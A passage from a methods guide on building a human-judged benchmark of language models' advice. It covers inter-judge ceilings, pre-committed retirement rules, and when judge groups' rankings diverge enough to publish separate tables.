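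The team should also report a human ceiling, which shows how well one person's idea of good advice satisfies another. It can treat all the points one judge weighted positively as that judge's ideal answer, then score that answer with another judge's weights. In the cancer scenario, the first judge's ideal answer scores only 0.43 with the second, and the second's scores 0.40 with the first. The team can then average such scores over all scenarios, separately within and between groups.

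The team should publish a rule for retiring the benchmark at the start. For example, it could promise to stop ranking the leading models once their scores are within the margin of error of the ceiling. It could also suspend comparisons with older models if more than a tenth of the points in new answers are missing from the lists, until judges have weighed those points and it has rescored every model. These limits are somewhat arbitrary, but fixing them early stops the team from choosing a date that suits a favoured model.

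### When one ranking is not justified

The clearest sign that the ranking depends on the judges is a reversal between groups. If model A leads in at least 95% of the honesty group's label sets and model B leads in at least 95% of the family group's, the team should publish a separate ranking for each group. Combining the groups could put either model first, depending on the groups' sizes, and would hide the reason for the difference. If only one pair of models reverses, the team can keep a single table and note that the order of that pair depends on the judges.

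Ten equally good models form 45 pairs, and about 0.2 reversals of this kind would occur among them by chance on average. To guard against this, the team can split the 200 judges into two random halves, rank the models under each half and calculate tau between the two rankings. It repeats this 1,000 times. If the tau between the real groups is lower than 95% of these values, the groups probably rank the models differently.

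The team also can't justify a single ranking if nearly all the models fall into one tier, or if removing one family's points changes which models lead. In the first case, it needs more judges or scenarios, or it should say that the models are too close to separate. In the second, it needs a broader pool of answers before it ranks the models.

If no reversal appears, the team can publish one ranking for British adults, but it can't assume that the ranking holds for groups it hasn't compared. Churchgoers and non-churchgoers, for example, might rank the models in opposite orders. Anyone could test this with the public individual weights, without new judging, if the team had asked the judges whether they go to church.
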